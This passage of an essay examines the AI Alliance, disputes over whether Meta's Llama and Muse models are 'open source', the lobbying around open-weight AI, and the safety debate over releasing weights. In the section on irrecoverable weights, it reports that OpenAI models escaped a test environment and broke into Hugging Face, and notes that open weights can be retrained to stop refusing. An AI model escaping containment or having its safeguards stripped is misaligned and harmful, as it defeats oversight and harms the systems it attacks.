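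Later Llama licences kept these terms and added another. In February 2025 the Open Source Initiative complained in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the licences excluded people in the European Union. It also accused Meta of "open washing", which means calling a product open to benefit from the name without meeting the requirements of openness. The Llama 4 clause, as quoted on the Open Source Initiative's forum, is narrower than the complaint suggests, because it withholds only the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU.

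Lazzaro also quoted researchers who called Meta's claim "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest", but did not name their paper, *Open (For Business)* (2023) by Widder, Whittaker and West. In the paper, the phrase describes a whole class of claims about openness, with Meta's claim about Llama 2 as the example. The licence is a small part of the paper's argument. Widder and colleagues say that even a completely open model does little to spread power, because few organisations can afford the computing needed to build a large model from scratch or run one at scale. They add that the model's maker sets the standards others build on and gets free labour from outside developers. They take no position on whether openness is good or bad in general, and grant that the most open projects allow real scrutiny and reuse.

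In the alliance's defence, openness does come in degrees, so Raghavan's idea of levels was reasonable. Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023), in *Opening up ChatGPT*, rated chatbots separately on their code, training data, weights, licence, documentation and other components. But many of the self-described open-source projects they surveyed had inherited undocumented data of doubtful legality, and few shared the data used to train their models to follow instructions.

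The alliance eventually published a definition, though without the levels. Its *Defining Open Source AI*, which is undated but cites a page from March 2025, offers a "working definition" that says an open-source foundation model should let a technically trained person use, modify, study and share it. This typically needs the weights, the code for running the model, a permissive licence and some documentation. The alliance encourages developers to release training data and training code but does not require either.

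The definition's first example is the Llama family, but the alliance does not explain how a licence with a user limit and a list of forbidden purposes counts as permissive. The definition also lists OLMo, a more transparent model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute's director, Ali Farhadi, praised the Llama models but said "they are just not open source", according to The Decoder's *Meta accused of open washing AI models, clashing with open source purists*.

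The alliance defends this looseness by arguing that a "monolithic definition" could discourage companies from releasing their best models, and that narrow legal definitions could leave a few large firms in control of the technology. In its principles, it expects degrees of openness to "naturally emerge" from what makes sense for each contributor. This approach may well produce more releases, but it lets each company decide what "open" means.

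In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative released a definition of open-source AI that covers code, weights and training data as well as the licence. Gizmodo's *What Does Open-Source AI Actually Mean?* notes that Llama did not meet it, partly because Meta had not fully disclosed its training data. Meta replied that there is no single definition.

### What Meta has released since

By 2026 Meta was releasing some models on freer terms than Llama's while keeping its best work closed. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a personal computer, under the Apache 2.0 licence (Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*). The Open Source Initiative's two complaints about the Llama licence do not apply to Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use the model for any purpose. The following month Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it planned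 to open the weights (Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls the model "open-weight", which is more exact than "open source", the term Meta had used for Llama. Meta acknowledged that Muse Spark Open was weaker than a model it had introduced earlier the same week, and Sina's *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术保持闭源* (2026) reported that Meta was keeping its most advanced technology closed. None of this breaks a promise to the alliance, because Nick Clegg had said at its launch that members would cooperate whether or not they shared their models.

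### Commercial interests and lobbying

The word "open" also matters legally. The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of its rules. Kai Zenner, a policy adviser at the European Parliament, pointed out that the act contains conflicting definitions of the term. The Decoder reported that critics suspected Meta of using the label to get the exemption. The exemption would help Meta less now, since Constantin reports that it doesn't cover frontier models.

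O'Brien, reporting for the Associated Press on launch day, wrote that technology leaders in both camps were calling for regulation while lobbying to make the rules work in their favour. The dispute was about profit as well as safety. Chris Padilla of IBM called rivals' warnings about open-source AI "a classic regulatory capture approach", meaning that companies were seeking rules to protect them from competition. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for the same purpose.

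Padilla and the alliance's critics could both be right. On the day the alliance launched, IBM's policy staff published recommendations asking governments to regulate risky uses of AI and reject policies that would "sacrifice openness". Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* noted that much of the same language appeared in the alliance's goals. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was frank about his company's interest. He told investors, in a call quoted by Euronews (2024), that open-source software often becomes an industry standard, and that when other companies build on Meta's technology, Meta can more easily bring their innovations into its own products. Widder and colleagues were struck that some of the loudest calls to exempt open-source AI from regulation came from the companies it was supposed to challenge.

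A commercial motive does not make an argument wrong. The alliance was also joined by CERN and the US National Science Foundation, which do not sell AI models, and Lazzaro thought such members provided "some sense of balance". But they can balance the alliance's policy work only if they have a say in it, and the trade association that now does the lobbying gives votes to its higher-paying members.

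The sides had shifted by the summer of 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research. On 24 July IBM, Meta and other companies signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Microsoft also signed, less than three years after Padilla accused it of spreading fear about open source. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend.

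Anthropic did not sign the letter opposing tighter restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never sought a ban on such models and that he was not trying to protect American firms from competition. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Tech Brew's *An open and not-so-shut debate* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both lobbied privately for tighter restrictions, which, if true, would contradict the letter OpenAI signed.

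Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests looking at how each company makes money. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they can run, while Nvidia gains from almost any model that needs its chips. AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI* points out that IBM and Dell, both founding members of the AI Alliance, also sell more computing and services when companies can choose among many models. These financial interests explain the 2026 lobbying fairly well, except for the signatures of Google and OpenAI.

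Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched its own coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, to build open tools for defending software and AI agents against attack. IBM and Red Hat were among the first partners. *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, published by Nvidia, lists more than 120 organizations, including AI Alliance members such as Dell, Intel and Hugging Face, but not Meta or any university. Nvidia wants governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", so the new group competes with the AI Alliance as an advocate for open models in Washington.

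### What universities lend and gain

Wai Chee Dimock, a literary scholar who taught at Yale, is the only known critic to mention the University of Tokyo. In *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call*, written for Scientific American soon after the launch, she calls the membership "impressive" and lists the university in a "deliberately eclectic" group of academic institutions. She hoped that such varied members would teach the public about AI and start a debate on how open it should be.

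Dimock criticises Meta and IBM, arguing that openness should extend to the labour and data behind a model, which companies seldom discuss. OpenAI had relied on Kenyan workers, paid less than $2 an hour, to label toxic text, and content moderators in Kenya were suing Meta over their pay and conditions. Within a day of the alliance's launch, Meta announced an image generator trained on 1.1 billion Facebook and Instagram photos. Dimock wrote that this kind of "openness" could amount to exploiting users' privacy and property. IBM had frozen hiring for thousands of back-office jobs that it expected AI to take over.

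The complaint about working conditions applies to most large AI companies, and Dimock makes it about OpenAI too. It is still a fair test for an alliance that promotes responsible AI. Meeting the alliance's definition would not help a model pass that test, because a developer can meet it without disclosing who labelled the data or where the data came from.

Dimock's article also gives some idea of how a university's name helps the alliance. She acknowledges NASA, CERN and the universities before discussing the conduct of the two companies in charge. Lazzaro makes the same concession, but in a different order. A coalition of only Meta, IBM and chipmakers would have looked like a trade group. Gizmodo still described the alliance that way, calling it a "lobbying coalition" for Meta's version of open source.

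A university gets less in return, at least in influence. Its researchers may gain useful contacts, and it could press for fuller disclosure of training data, which would appeal to scientists. There is no public sign that the University of Tokyo has tried to do so or has contributed to the alliance's policy positions.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The safety objection doesn't depend on how the alliance defines its terms or who sponsors it. A company that runs a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse, ban users and fix faults. If it releases the weights, it can do none of this for copies on other people's computers. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden named the removal of safeguards as a security risk of open weights, but also cited their "substantial benefits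 to innovation".

O'Brien collected three warnings at the time of the launch. David Evan Harris of Berkeley thought that existing models could boost disinformation campaigns during elections, and compared AI to the atomic research in the film *Oppenheimer*. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a longtime critic of Meta, called it "completely irresponsible" to release models to the public while there were no guardrails. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was concerned about a future AI so capable that it could set up its own biological laboratory. He admitted that companies also had commercial reasons to oppose open source.

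LeCun answered that talk of doomsday was helping those who wanted to ban open research. He argued that if AI is to hold all human knowledge and culture, everyone must be able to contribute to it, so the platforms have to be open. This argument is more about power than safety. Clegg came closer to answering the objection when he said that openness lets more people work on making AI safe. But their work can only improve later versions, not the copies of a flawed model that people have already downloaded.

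Harris's worry about disinformation has a more direct reply. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* agrees with the philosopher Seth Lazar that the cost of writing lies is not what limits influence campaigns, so a model that writes them more cheaply may change little. This reply does not work for Sutskever's example, because a lack of expertise is an obstacle for someone who wants to make a biological weapon.

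Companies that favour open models now accept that a release is irreversible. IBM, Meta and the other signatories of the Nvidia letter acknowledged that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

They had a recent example from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a founding member of the AI Alliance. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models, but they refused on security grounds. According to Nvidia, it instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and examined more than 17,000 actions. The incident shows that keeping weights closed does not prevent serious harm and that a defender can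 need a model it controls, but it does not show that open release helps defenders more than attackers overall.

Amodei doubts that it does, particularly in biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deploy. He would use tests before release to decide the matter, and mentions research that may make open models safer. Less capable models would be exempt, including most of those a university is likely to publish.

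### How far open models trail closed ones

The safety concerns about open models grow more urgent as these models catch up with closed ones, and by late 2026 they were only a little behind. Amodei wrote in July that Chinese developers could get within a few months of the American frontier by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Many of these developers release their models' weights. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model could therefore soon appear in a downloadable one, whatever Meta publishes.

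American open models were further behind. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, judged that Muse Spark Open had helped cut their distance from the best Chinese ones roughly in half. Lambert (2026) adds in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than any Western one.

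The strength of the Chinese models has also raised the question of whether American companies should be allowed to use them. In the Anthropic post, Amodei mentioned reports that some US officials were considering a ban. He thought a ban would do nothing to prevent misuse, because the people likely to misuse a model are rarely legitimate American businesses. Zuckerberg also opposes restrictions on foreign models, and wants American open models to become the best in the world. In August he said American developers needed relief from hurdles, and complained that foreign laboratories do not face the same limits on training data (Japan Today's *Meta releases new AI model as Zuckerberg lays out vision*).
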